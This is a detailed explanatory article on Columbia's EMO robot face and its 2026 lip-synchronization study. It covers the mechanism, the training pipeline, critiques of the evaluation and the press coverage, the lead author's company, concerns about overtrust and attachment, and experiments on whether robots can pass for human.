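# The Columbia EMO lip-sync robot and concerns about humanlike machines

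## The EMO robot and the worries it raised

EMO is a robot head with a soft silicone face. Engineers at Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab in New York built it to find out how a machine might learn facial expressions. The head sits on a base that houses its computer, and it has cameras in its eyeballs, a microphone and a speaker. On 14 January 2026, *Science Robotics* published the lab's newest results. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* that EMO could move its lips in time with speech in English and in ten languages they had not trained it on. Engineers call this lip synchronization, which means matching a mouth's shapes and timing to the speech people hear.

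The news site Live Science covered the paper in *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately*, which opens by asking whether readers can be certain that the person talking to them is "100% absolutely not a robot" and suggests that soon they might not be so sure. The article also says EMO moves its mouth "exactly like a human", but its builders call their robots "still far from natural". Hod Lipson, who directs the lab, admitted that EMO had trouble with hard sounds such as B and with sounds that pucker the lips, such as W. The builders' own worry was about how a likeable machine might affect people's feelings and trust.

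Some vocabulary helps in following the discussion. A social robot is one that interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture or expression. An android is a robot that looks like a human being, and EMO is a partial case, with human features but no hair, no body and a bluish skin. Human-robot interaction is the research field that studies how people and robots deal with each other. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a mechanism can move; a door on its hinge has one. EMO's lip mechanism has ten: four at the corners of the mouth, three in the upper lip, two in the lower lip and one in the jaw. (Live Science gave ten to each of the face's 26 motors, which would come to 260.)

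### From Eva to EMO

The lab built expressive faces before it worked on lip movement. Its first widely documented face was Eva, an adult-sized head. *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020) made the plans freely available so that other researchers could build one for about $900. One of the Japanese androids in the paper's comparison cost $165,000. Eva had 25 motors, twelve of which pulled on the silicone mask through steel wires to produce six expressions: joy, sadness, surprise, anger, fear and disgust. When Eva talked, it only opened and closed its jaw along with a synthetic voice. Faraj and colleagues remarked in passing that some humanoids elsewhere were already "almost indistinguishable from humans" in looks and facial movement, so the idea that a robot might look like a person was not new in 2026, even within this lab.

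EMO appeared in March 2024, when Hu, Boyuan Chen and colleagues published *Human-robot facial coexpression*. If a robot waits to see a smile before copying it, its smile comes late and looks insincere. The team therefore gave EMO two models, described for Columbia in *Robot, can you say 'Cheese'?* (Evarts, 2024). One uses small changes in a person's face to predict the coming expression, and the other works out the motor commands to produce the same expression on the robot. EMO learned to predict a smile about 840 milliseconds before the person smiled, early enough for both to smile together.

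For people who work with such machines, this was a practical gain. Chaona Chen, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of Glasgow, commented in Science News' *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile* that many people who meet a social robot for the first time "are disappointed by how limited it is". Hu and his co-authors went further and argued that a simultaneous smile feels more genuine because the robot has to infer the person's emotional state correctly to produce it. It may well feel that way, but the two models handle facial movement, and neither contains anything that represents a feeling in the robot.

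The 2026 work added speech. Wires can only pull, so the new lip mechanism uses linkages that can also push the silicone, which lets the mouth pucker and close tightly enough for a P or an M. EMO learned to use the mechanism from camera recordings of trial movements and computer-generated video of how its mouth should look.

### Why give a robot a lifelike face

Hu and colleagues see uses in education, cognitive stimulation and elder care, where they hope conversation with a robot might slow cognitive decline. Columbia Engineering's press release, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), adds entertainment and medicine. These uses are still hopes, since the paper's experiments concern the accuracy of the lips and involved no pupils or patients.

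Lipson expects humanoid robots to become common and assumes they will have faces. He says that unless they move their eyes and lips properly, "they will forever remain uncanny". "Uncanny" refers to the uncanny valley, a proposed drop in comfort when a figure looks almost, but not quite, human. He told The Debrief that lip motion is about half the problem, since people in conversation look at the speaker's lips half the time.

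The paper's abstract also says the lips get "nearly half of our visual attention", but the body of the paper gives a share of 50 to 55 percent for noisy surroundings, where listeners need to see the lips to follow the words. Live Science cites a 2021 eye-tracking study in which people looked at their partner's face 87 percent of the time, and at the mouth for only 10 to 15 percent of that time. In a quiet room, then, the lips may get closer to a tenth of a listener's attention than to half. A badly moving mouth can still bother people who are not staring at it. Martina Mara of Johannes Kepler University Linz, who studies how people feel about humanlike robots, was impressed by the lips, but said in Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?* that people usually respond to "the overall consistency of the face".

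Mara accepts part of the case for lifelike machines, saying that a very humanlike robot can make interaction more intuitive for people without technical training. Lipson makes the same argument through the history of interfaces, which moved from punch cards to text screens, then graphics, then touch. In his account, a face would be the next step, and nobody would have to learn to use it.

### Who warned of what

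Hu and colleagues give their warning in one short paragraph near the end of the paper. They write that as robots get better at connecting with people emotionally, "this ability could be exploited to gain trust from unsuspecting users". They add that even well-meant applications could create emotional ties "to the detriment of normal social relationships". They ask designers to guard against emotional manipulation and overtrust (relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants). They consider children, older adults and people with cognitive decline most exposed.

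The people most exposed to these risks are largely the robots' intended users. The paper proposes uses in education, which would involve children, and in elder care, where the hope of slowing cognitive decline would bring in people who already suffer from it. Trust is both a benefit and a risk. The paper's introduction warns that people may lose trust in a robot whose lips do not move properly, and in 2024 Hu had praised the simultaneous smile because it "helps in building trust between humans and robots". But a robot that earns trust by its manner can serve a fraudster as well as a patient. The paper supports its warning about these risks with references to earlier writing on care robots, on the human terms in which people talk about machines, and on robots and morality. The study did not measure trust or attachment, so the warning is a considered opinion rather than a finding.

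Lipson told Science News Explores that people have feelings for puppies and teddy bears, "but at least they don't mistake it to be a human". He does not want people to mistake machines for humans, because some might then choose to connect emotionally with a robot instead of with other people. In the same article, Mara described a danger that exists even when people know a robot is not human. She said a highly humanlike design may strengthen the tendency to anthropomorphize, or attribute human traits such as feelings or intentions to nonhuman things. People could then form attachments to a device or begin to care about its "well being". She thinks society should consider carefully whether it wants to blur the line between robots and humans in this way.

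Lipson and Mara both fear misplaced attachment, but they disagree, at least implicitly, about how it arises. Lipson thinks the trouble starts when someone mistakes the robot for a person, while Mara thinks someone can know exactly what the robot is and still come to worry about it. Lipson's own reaction is some evidence for her view. He knows as well as anyone how the robot works, but he still responds when a robot smiles at him. "I'm a jaded roboticist," he said in Columbia's release, "but I can't help but smile back."

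Much of the news coverage repeated the press release, so few readers would have seen these distinctions. SciTechDaily's *This Robot Learned to Talk by Watching Humans on YouTube* (2026) carries the byline of Columbia's engineering school. New Atlas retold the release's account of a robot that practised in front of a mirror and then watched hours of YouTube, though the paper mentions neither a mirror nor YouTube. The Express Tribune's *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans* (2026), a story credited to Reuters, gave the same account.

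Copying the release also affected coverage of the risks. The release mentions "risks and controversies" and quotes Lipson's advice to "go slowly and carefully", but it doesn't identify the risks or who would bear them. The paper's warning mentions children and older people, but the release's section on risks does not. Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* (2026), which drew on the paper, included the warning. Other outlets added their own emotional reactions. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying* calls the video unnerving but credits the robot with "perfect lip movements", though its builders do not claim the movements are perfect.

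### The lead author's company

Yuhang Hu, who led the study for his doctorate, also founded AheadForm, which makes lifelike robot heads. The Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报) reports in *三个月两轮数亿元融资，雷军追投的机器人公司只做一件事* that he started the company in 2024, while still a doctoral student at Columbia, and that it works almost entirely on robot faces. In *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮*, 周 (2026) traces the company's technology back to EMO and counts seven rounds of funding since 2024, the latest in July 2026.

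The *Science Robotics* paper discloses part of this. A footnote on the first page gives AheadForm, Inc., New York, as Hu's present address, but does not mention that he founded the company or that it makes the kind of machine the paper describes. The paper also declares that its authors have no competing interests, although the company already existed when the journal received the manuscript in March 2025. Such declarations let readers weigh results against what the authors stand to gain, so a founder's interest would seem to belong in one. The omission does not make the measurements wrong, and the team put its data and code online for others to check. But it does affect how to read the paper's optimism about lifelike faces, and perhaps its warnings too, since they come from someone with a commercial reason to build such faces anyway.

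Live Science's January article says that Hu's team "is not the only one" working on more lifelike humanoids, and gives as an example the eerily realistic head that a Chinese company showed on video in October 2025. That company was AheadForm. *Chinese tech company develops creepy ultra-lifelike robot face*, Live Science's earlier report on the video, names Hu as the founder and cites his 2024 smile study. The January article's example of another team's work therefore comes from Hu's own company.

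The October article also draws on the company's website, which recommends such heads for schools, hospitals and service counters because workers there depend on "trust and rapport" with the people they deal with. AheadForm was not yet selling its heads then. Three months later, Hu was first author on a paper that warned of machines winning the trust of unsuspecting users.

In a later interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 (第一财经, *对话首形科技U航*, 2026), Hu was asked whether he would fall in love with his robot. He answered that love was a strong word, but that people will come to like AI and that this cannot be stopped. He described a robot as compensation for people at times of emotional emptiness, and as a new companion that does not replace old companions or family. He also welcomed regulation, partly as a check on exaggerated claims about what the machines can do. His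 answers don't directly contradict the paper, but the paper treats harm to ordinary relationships as a risk even where intentions are good, while Hu emphasizes what the robot is meant to be. Whether a robot companion adds to someone's relationships or harms them depends on how people use it, whatever its maker intended.

### Six concerns that can come apart

Between them, the engineers, the outside researchers and the journalists raised or touched on six separate concerns:

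- People may take the machine for a human being.
- The face may unsettle them.
- They may see a mind in it and credit it with wishes, feelings or a welfare of its own.
- They may trust it more than it deserves.
- Its expressions may deceive them about feelings, so that they believe it likes them or cares about them.
- They may become attached to it, although it cannot return the attachment.

These reactions can occur separately. A child can be attached to a teddy bear and still know that it is a toy. A driver can trust a navigation system too much even though it has no face. Someone may know that EMO is a robot, find it pleasant, and still believe that its smile expresses affection.

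Some of these worries even conflict with each other. Someone unsettled by a robot's face has usually noticed that something is off, and so is unlikely to mistake it for a human. ISPR is a society for research on "presence", the state in which people stop noticing the technology in front of them. Its editor, introducing the Columbia release in *Columbia U. engineers build a robot that learns to lip sync* (2026), observed that a mismatch between voice and lips draws attention to the technology. Better lip movements therefore remove an accidental reminder that a machine is speaking.

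Mistaking a robot for a person and becoming attached to one call for different remedies. Lipson's team gives EMO a blue tint so that nobody will mistake it for a person, but the tint does not protect a lonely man who knows what EMO is and looks forward to talking to it every evening.

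## How EMO learned to speak and what the study tested

EMO's mouth is a sheet of silicone stretched over motors, so unlike a cartoon mouth, it can't form every shape an animator might want. The silicone also lags behind the motors and pulls back on them. Hu and colleagues had to build lips that could form the shapes of speech, and then find out which motor commands would form them at each moment of a sentence.

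### The lips

Two stacked motors at each corner of the mouth can pull the corner back or push it forward into a pucker. The upper lip's holder turns outward as it comes down, forming the pout for a W or U sound. The lower lip's holder tilts outward on an unmotorized hinge as the lip rises, so that the soft edge stays in contact.

Small magnetic connectors glued to the skin hold the face in place. The team had to correct the mouth many times, and the magnets let them pull a face off, change its shape and snap it back on. With a cable-driven face, they would have had to reset the cables' starting positions as they went.

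The team designed the mechanism for 24 consonants and 16 vowels but needed only 12 basic mouth shapes, called visemes, to cover them. Sounds that look much the same on the lips, such as P, B and M, can share a viseme.

### Babbling in front of a camera

EMO started with no link between its motors and speech. The team let the robot move its face at random, which roboticists call motor babbling, after the sounds babies make before they can talk. A camera filmed the face, and the computer stored each frame with the motor command that produced it, for a total of 20,000 pairs.

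To use the dictionary, the computer has to judge how alike two pictures are. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly because most of the pixels have little to do with the lips. The team therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into 16 numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. With so few numbers, the network has to keep what changes from frame to frame, such as the lips, teeth and jaw, and drop most of what stays the same. A second term in the training keeps the numbers close to a standard bell curve, which helps similar faces get similar numbers.

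### A synthetic EMO to copy

The dictionary gives a command for each face, but it doesn't show which faces match a given sentence. The team used Wav2Lip to find those faces, a program that Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues introduced in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020). Wav2Lip takes a video of a face and a recording of speech, and redraws the mouth to match the speech. Its makers trained it using a second network that detects when lips are out of sync with the sound.

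Hu and colleagues turned text into audio with a speech synthesizer, then ran Wav2Lip on that audio and the babbling footage. This produced a video in which EMO seemed to speak words the real robot had never spoken.

Before looking up these synthetic frames in the dictionary, the team had to make them comparable with real ones. They trained the autoencoder on the 20,000 real frames first, then continued with 5,173 synthetic frames mixed in, so that a real and a synthetic picture of the same mouth would get similar numbers. For each synthetic frame the computer then searched for the closest real one. If $L'_t$ stands for the 16 numbers of the synthetic frame at time $t$, and $L_i$ for those of real frame $i$, it picked the $i$ with the smallest distance

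$$d(L'_t, L_i) = \lVert L'_t - L_i \rVert_2 .$$

This is straight-line distance in 16 dimensions instead of three. The motor command stored with the closest frame became the command for that moment of speech. The team added random noise for variety and repeated the matching, refining the data each time, until they were satisfied after four rounds.

### Smooth movement and closed lips

The robot's mouth tends to jitter if the system looks up the command for each frame separately, because two similar pictures may have rather different commands. The last part of the system, which the team calls a facial action transformer, turns the separate frames into continuous movement. A transformer is a neural network suited to sequences. This one takes the two previous motor commands and the 16-number descriptions of two consecutive target frames, and predicts the next two commands. The team trained it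 on the 20,000 real frames and on the same frames in reverse order.

Training reduces the average difference between the predicted motor positions and the correct ones. Since viewers easily notice a gap between lips that should be shut, the team added a further penalty, the closure loss, to get a tight seal on B, P and M:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{closure}} = k_0\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max(0,\hat{A}_{t,0}-A_{t,0}) + k_1\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max(0,A_{t,1}-\hat{A}_{t,1}) + k_2\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max(0,A_{t,4}-\hat{A}_{t,4})$$

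Here $A$ is the correct position of a motor at time $t$ and $\hat{A}$ is the predicted one. The indices 0, 1 and 4 stand for the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw, and the constants $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ set their weights. Because $\max(0,x)$ is zero whenever $x$ is negative, each term counts errors in only one direction, presumably the one that leaves the mouth too open. If the jaw should be at 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 adds $0.1 \times k_2$ to the closure loss, while a prediction of 0.9 adds nothing. The total loss is the average error plus the closure loss times a factor $\lambda$.

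The formula as printed covers every frame and doesn't treat B, P or M differently, so a mouth slightly too open in the middle of an "ah" counts as much as one that doesn't fully close on a B. This may partly explain why Lipson still reported trouble with B, though the paper's section on single words describes the closure in "blue" as accurate. The team tried words in six groups, from "mama" to "jump", and showed the results in pictures and video without scoring them.

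The motors may be another reason. *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a different robot head, which speaks Chinese and has 14 degrees of freedom around the mouth. The researchers note that the opening consonant usually takes up less than a fifth of a syllable, too little time for motors to finish closing the lips, so their system holds the consonant's mouth shape longer than a person would. People also start shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before making any sound, and Hu and colleagues propose adding this head start to EMO.

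When EMO speaks, text becomes audio, the audio becomes a synthetic video, and the video becomes motor commands. The robot therefore gets its movements from the video, although the paper's abstract describes it as inferring them "directly from speech audio". If Wav2Lip generates the wrong mouth shape for a word, EMO will reproduce the error.

### How closely the robot matched the video

The first test measured how well the robot copied its synthetic model. The team had EMO speak three passages written by ChatGPT, filmed it, and ran both the real and the synthetic frames through the autoencoder. They then calculated the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two sets of numbers, which would be zero for a perfect copy.

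The team compared the new method with two simpler ways of moving the mouth. One opens and closes the jaw according to the loudness of the sound, as many talking robots do. The other, nearest-neighbor landmarks, marks points along the outline of the lips in each synthetic frame and finds the recorded frame of EMO whose points match best. As controls, the team also shifted the new method's movements out of sync with the video and, separately, chose motor commands at random.

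| Method | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Nearest-neighbor landmarks | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random commands | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Loudness-driven jaw | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

The new method's error is about a thirtieth of the landmark method's and an even smaller fraction of the loudness-driven jaw's. But the test favored the new method, which finds its commands by closeness in the autoencoder's 16 numbers, the same closeness the test measures. The landmark method searches by a different kind of closeness, so it was bound to do worse on this test, regardless of how its results looked to a viewer.

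Some other results are odd too. Random commands scored better than the loudness-driven jaw in all three passages. Hu and colleagues explain that the random commands came from a collection of speech-like positions, while a jaw that only moves up and down can't round the lips or move their corners. That is reasonable, but a robot making random mouth shapes as it talks would hardly look better synchronized. On the same measure, lips half a second out of sync scored better than the landmark method.

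A shift of 0.033 seconds, about one frame of video, roughly quadrupled the error. (One passage in the paper gives the shift as 0.33 seconds, but the test description and results table both give 0.033.) The authors conclude from this that precise timing is crucial for intuitive interaction. The result shows that their error measure is sensitive to timing, but they did not check whether a person would notice so small a shift.

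### What 1,300 viewers chose

For the survey, the team recruited 1,300 people through an Amazon service that hires online workers, for one trial each. They cut the three passages into 13 clips of 2 to 7 seconds and showed each clip, five times in a row, to 100 people. The top of the screen showed a synthetic video of EMO's face with the desired lip movements. Three videos below it showed the real robot speaking the same words, one with the new method, one with the loudness-driven jaw and one with the landmark method. The team filmed the robot from about 30 degrees to the side to show the depth of its lips. Participants could replay all the videos before they chose.

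Participants chose the new method 812 times (62.46 percent), the loudness-driven jaw 301 times (23.15 percent) and the landmark method 187 times (14.38 percent). Guessing among the three videos would give each about a third. A chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected from guessing, gave 511.34, far more than chance could explain. The new method also came first in every clip, with 54 to 72 percent of the choices.

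People preferred the new lips to these two alternatives. The result is solid but modest, because even with the ideal version in view, more than a third of the participants picked one of the cruder methods.

Of the two cruder methods, participants preferred the jaw method, even though the landmark method had only roughly half to two thirds of its error. The jaw method drew more choices in 12 of the 13 clips and tied in the other. Participants gave no second choice, so the survey contains no full ranking. But among the 488 people who did not choose the new method, 301 chose the jaw method, a margin too large to attribute to chance.

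One likely explanation is rhythm. A jaw driven by loudness opens as the voice gets louder and closes as it gets quieter, so its timing is right even when the mouth shape is wrong. The landmark method picks each frame without regard to the one before, so the mouth may twitch between shapes. The error measure scores each frame separately and doesn't capture twitching. If this explanation is right, wrong shapes bothered viewers less than jerky movement did.

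Two details of the survey could also have contributed. Its synthetic videos came from another program, Heygem, so participants compared the robot with a different ideal from the one used in the measure. The supplement also describes the task in two ways: according to the main text, participants had to find the robot video closest to the synthetic one, but according to the screenshot's caption, they had to choose the lips most accurate "with the audio". Anyone who followed the second instruction would have had good reason to favor a jaw that moves with the sound.

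When two methods are both flawed, the error measure is a poor guide to how natural each looks to people. A method with one-thirtieth of the error doesn't necessarily look thirty times more natural, and it might not always look more natural at all. There is also no agreed alternative measure. Li and colleagues judged their robot by how well its movements correlated with a target and how abruptly they changed, so their results can't be compared with EMO's.

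The survey's results also differ by gender, a difference that appears in the supplement's tables but is not discussed there. Of the 703 women, 384 (54.6 percent) chose the new method, compared with 426 of the 595 men (71.6 percent). Two participants gave another gender, and both chose it. A gap of 17 points in groups this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Men and women may have looked at different things, or one group may have clicked more carelessly, which would pull its figures toward a third for each video. The survey data can't show which explanation is right. The new method led among both men and women, but the overall figure of 62 percent depends on the proportion of each who took part.

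Age is a bigger gap in the sample. The supplement describes the participants as balanced across age groups, but 1,279 of them were 45 or younger and only two were over 60. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence of how older people see EMO, even though the paper proposes the robot for elder care and raises concerns about older people's trust.

Hu and colleagues also tried to work out which sounds improved most with the new method. They compared five clips rich in lip closures and rounded vowels with five heavy in hissing sounds and open vowels. The new method averaged 67.6 percent on the first group and 57.4 percent on the second. But the first group contains the five clips where the method scored highest, and the second contains the five where it scored lowest. Four clips with the same listed sounds are split between the groups, two in each. Sorting clips by score will always produce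 a difference in scores, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence about sounds.

Earlier research on robot lips had included human studies, although the supplement justifies the survey's modest design by stating that none had been reported. In *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation* (2012), Ishi, Liu and colleagues tested their method on Geminoid-F, a female android, and had people rate its lip motion. The EMO paper cites related work by this team. Listening tests in *Body-conductive acoustic sensors in human-robot communication* (2012) also found that people understood a remote operator's speech better when they could see a Geminoid's lips move with it. The EMO paper opens by arguing that lips help people follow speech, but the study did not test this.

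### Eleven languages, one error measure

In the language test, EMO spoke one sentence each in French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. It also spoke English in a female voice and an older male voice. The average errors for the ten other languages fell within the range of errors for the female English voice, though the errors for Russian and Chinese varied somewhat more. The authors conclude from this that the system generalizes well and that training in one or a few languages can be enough for many.

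This test relies entirely on the measure that had not matched viewers' judgments in English. No speaker of Arabic or Korean judged the lips. The sample sizes in the results are counts of video frames, so one sentence in one voice can supply hundreds of data points. The target was again a synthetic video, so if the program drew an English-looking mouth for a Korean vowel, EMO would score well for copying it.

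EMO's own system has no model of any language. It takes an image of a mouth and reproduces its shape. Since human languages share most of their lip shapes, a robot that can copy the shapes of English can copy most of the others. Wav2Lip matches the shapes to the sounds of a language such as Arabic. The builders therefore don't need new recordings of the robot for each language, which is useful, but a smaller achievement than a robot learning to speak eleven languages.

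### What the study left out

The survey's three robot videos and one synthetic video all showed EMO's silicone face, so participants had no human speaker to compare it with and no reason to wonder whether the face was human. They were never in a room with the robot and did not talk with it. They also did not rate how much they trusted it, whether it made them uncomfortable, or whether they would want to see it again. The authors call the system real-time but do not report the delay between a text and the first lip movement, which would matter a good deal in conversation.

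The researchers acknowledge most of this in the supplement. They write that they did not set out to prove "a certain benchmark of realism", only to see whether their method improved on simpler ones. They suggest that later studies use expert raters and drop the synthetic reference, which they had included because untrained viewers gave inconsistent answers without it. If people need a reference to agree on whether a robot's lips look right, then a win under these conditions is weak evidence of how the lips would look to someone meeting EMO for the first time.

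### What became of this in the news

The 62 percent figure is a share of votes among three versions of one robot, but Live Science presented the survey as the test that a "convincing humanoid" had to pass before its makers unveiled it. That framing makes the figure sound like a measure of how human EMO seems, which fits the article's statement that EMO moves its mouth "exactly like a human". The landmark method searched recordings of EMO's own face, but the article wrongly describes it as copying movements that the robot "had seen others make".

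The article's mistake about the motors seems to come from combining two correct numbers. The lips have ten degrees of freedom, and Columbia Engineering's 2024 report *A robot named ‘Emo’ can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds* gives 26 actuators for the whole head.

The Independent's *A robot learned to lip sync after watching hours of YouTube videos* repeats the press release's most popular detail in its headline. The paper describes only footage of EMO's own face. At about 30 frames a second, which the one-frame shift of 0.033 seconds suggests, the 20,000 real frames would last about eleven minutes and the 5,173 synthetic frames less than three.

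Lipson himself gave a version of the popular account. In The Debrief's *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*, he explained that the robot's AI learns "by watching humans and then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing". Much of this matches the paper. The camera that films EMO serves as the mirror, and the search for the nearest frame is the comparing. The learning from humans happened in Wav2Lip, a program that others had trained years earlier on large collections of filmed speech and that EMO's builders used ready-made. Creative Machines Lab's *hello world_*, the project's web page, also describes EMO as learning "by observing humans". The team may have done further training that it left out of the paper. If not, the popular account makes a fairly simple piece of engineering sound too much like a child's development.

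The release also calls the approach a "vision-to-action" language model, or VLA, and Live Science reports that participants voted for the "VLA". The paper does not use the term. It describes an autoencoder and a transformer that work on pictures and motor positions. ChatGPT wrote the passages used in the tests.

### How much people look at a speaker's mouth

The paper's figure of 50 to 55 percent for gaze at the lips in noisy surroundings goes back to a 1998 experiment in which ten people watched filmed monologues on a large screen while recorded party noise played. They looked at the mouth about 55 percent of the time in the loudest condition and about 35 percent with little or no noise. The researchers counted any gaze at the lower part of the face as gaze at the mouth, so both figures overstate how much people looked at the mouth itself.

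The much lower figure in Live Science comes from a study of live conversation. In *Evaluation of an eye tracking setup for studying visual attention*, Vehlen, Spenthof and colleagues (2021) had 42 young women talk with a female research assistant for about 17 minutes and tracked their eyes while they listened. The women spent 46 percent of their listening time looking at her eyes, and 10 to 15 percent each on the mouth, the nose and the rest of the face. Live Science, however, gives the mouth's share as a percentage of only the time spent looking at the face. The area counted as the mouth was also smaller than in 1998, which explains some of the difference between 35 percent and 10 to 15 percent.

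In real conversation, people also look less at their partner's eyes and more at the mouth as noise rises. Hadley, Brimijoin and Whitmer (2019) found this in *Speech, movement, and gaze behaviours during dyadic conversation in noise*, for which they seated 30 people in pairs inside a ring of loudspeakers and varied the noise from 54 to 78 decibels. The participants' average age was 61, and many had some hearing loss. Good lip movement would therefore matter more for a robot in a loud canteen, or with a listener who is hard of hearing, than in a quiet office.

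People also differ a great deal in where they look. Rogers, Speelman and colleagues (2018), in *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction*, found that some people look mostly at the eyes and others mostly at the mouth, and that each person's habit stays fairly stable, so an average describes many people badly. Gaze is also only a rough guide to attention, since people can see a mouth moving while they look at the eyes. People who look at the mouth only a small share of the time may still notice when the lips don't close for a B.

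## Whether a robot could be mistaken for a person

The EMO survey doesn't test whether people can tell robots from humans, the question Live Science raised, because every video showed the same silicone face. The question is also too loose for any single experiment, since the answer depends on how closely and how long people look. A passenger on a moving bus can mistake a shop-window dummy for a woman in a coat, but people sharing an office with an excellent android would probably recognize it as a machine within a few hours.

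The claim that a machine passes for human is meaningful only if the conditions are stated. A machine passes if someone with no other information takes it for a person at a given distance and for a given time. The result also depends on whether the observer is in the same room as the machine or sees it on a screen, and on whether the observer has any reason for suspicion. Most of all, it depends on whether the observer can only look at the machine or can also watch it move, hear its voice, talk with it and touch it.

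### Words alone, or the whole body

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing or hearing either. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later proposed the Total Turing Test, which includes the body that Turing's test left out. *Toward the search for the perfect blade runner* (Epstein et al., 2022) traces it to a 1989 paper. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) describes it as requiring robotic as well as linguistic abilities. Android researchers interpret the test broadly, and an article on an LSE blog includes appearance and emotion among its requirements.

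A robot that talks to someone across a table must look, move, sound and converse like a person, all at once, to be mistaken for one. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that tested only one or two of these, so the answer has to be pieced together.

### What people see in two seconds

The best-known experiment on whether a robot can look human is about twenty years old. Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University had built Repliee, a silicone copy of a Japanese newsreader, and Scientific American's *Android Science* describes how he tested it. A curtain opened for two seconds, and participants had to name the color of a cloth behind it. Nobody told them that Repliee was sitting there too. When the android kept still, 70 percent realized they had seen a robot. When it made the tiny movements that people make without noticing, only 30 percent did.

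The participants were busy with the cloth, however, and some of those who failed to spot a robot may have given the figure no thought. The experiment shows that an android can go unnoticed at a glance, and that a little movement makes this much more likely. Ishiguro thought that mistaking an android for a person was possible for two seconds or ten, "but a whole day is not".

Visitors' reactions to his next android give a rough idea of what happens after the glimpse. Geminoid HI-1, which he presented in 2006, is a seated copy of Ishiguro, and a person elsewhere speaks through it by remote control. Ishiguro and Nishio (2007) write in *Building artificial humans to understand humans* that most visitors at first thought somebody was waiting for them. On a closer look, they soon realized that it was a robot and became nervous, but a short conversation put them at ease. This account comes from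 the builders' recollections of what visitors told them and includes no counts.

A robot may seem less human on video than in person. *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, a 2014 study of whether people copy an android's expressions, used a lifelike android of Albert Einstein's head and shoulders. The researchers suggested that the humanlike features dominate in person, while the artificial movement stands out more on video, and gave this as a reason to expect people to copy the android more readily in person. If they are right, people who have seen EMO only on video may have noticed its faults more easily than they would have in person.

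### Movement without a human face

Researchers can also test movement separately, by using a robot that nobody would mistake for a person and asking people what is controlling it. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, did this with iCub, a child-sized robot with a plastic face. Participants did a button-pressing task with the robot in what IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* calls a joint action experiment. Sometimes a person controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did, with reaction times that varied within the human range. Participants then had to judge whether a person or a program was controlling the robot's presses.

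When the program was in control, participants were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that the robot had passed a nonverbal Turing test. But when a person was in control, participants recognized this more than half the time, so they answered "human" somewhat more often for a person than for the program. They may have picked up on the program's timing, which had the same range as human timing but a different distribution. In its report on the study, Inverse wrote that such robots are far from able to pass for people.

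Later experiments follow the same plan. *React to This (RTT)* proposes a test in which a judge has one minute with an embodied character and decides whether it is autonomous or under remote control. *AI or Human?* (2025) describes a spoken version with a robot that can also find its way around, recognize people and handle objects. In both tests the judge is trying to identify the controller, because the body is visibly not human.

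### The robot people took for a woman in a suit

The Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented its new humanoid robot, IRON, in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025. It crossed the stage so smoothly that many viewers thought it was a fake. "It's just a woman in a suit," people murmured, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025).

Gordon (2025) reported in Fortune that an Xpeng engineer cut open the company's robot, IRON, to dispel rumors that it was human, and Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* gives the same explanation. The engineer opened the covering of one leg to show the mechanism underneath, and IRON then walked off. New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) and newmobility.news place this 24 hours after the launch, while Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* places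 it during the launch. Some skeptics still suggested that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg.

This is the strongest public sign that a robot's walk can look human, but the comparison was an easy one. Reid (2025) noted in *Xpeng IRON robot cut open in front of everyone* that IRON has no face. The doubters were comparing it with a woman whose skin, eyes and mouth were hidden under a costume, so IRON only had to match a human figure and gait, seen from the audience or in a video clip. Nobody counted the doubters, and a rumor that its robot was too good to be true did Xpeng no harm.

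People who suspect a trick normally look for signs of a machine, but at a robot launch the obvious trick is a hidden person. The viewers had seen many people in costumes but no robot that walked like this one, so a costume was a sensible guess.

### Typed conversation

Machines do very well at passing for people when no body is involved. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that people who chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human. The journal version of May 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds a longer test.

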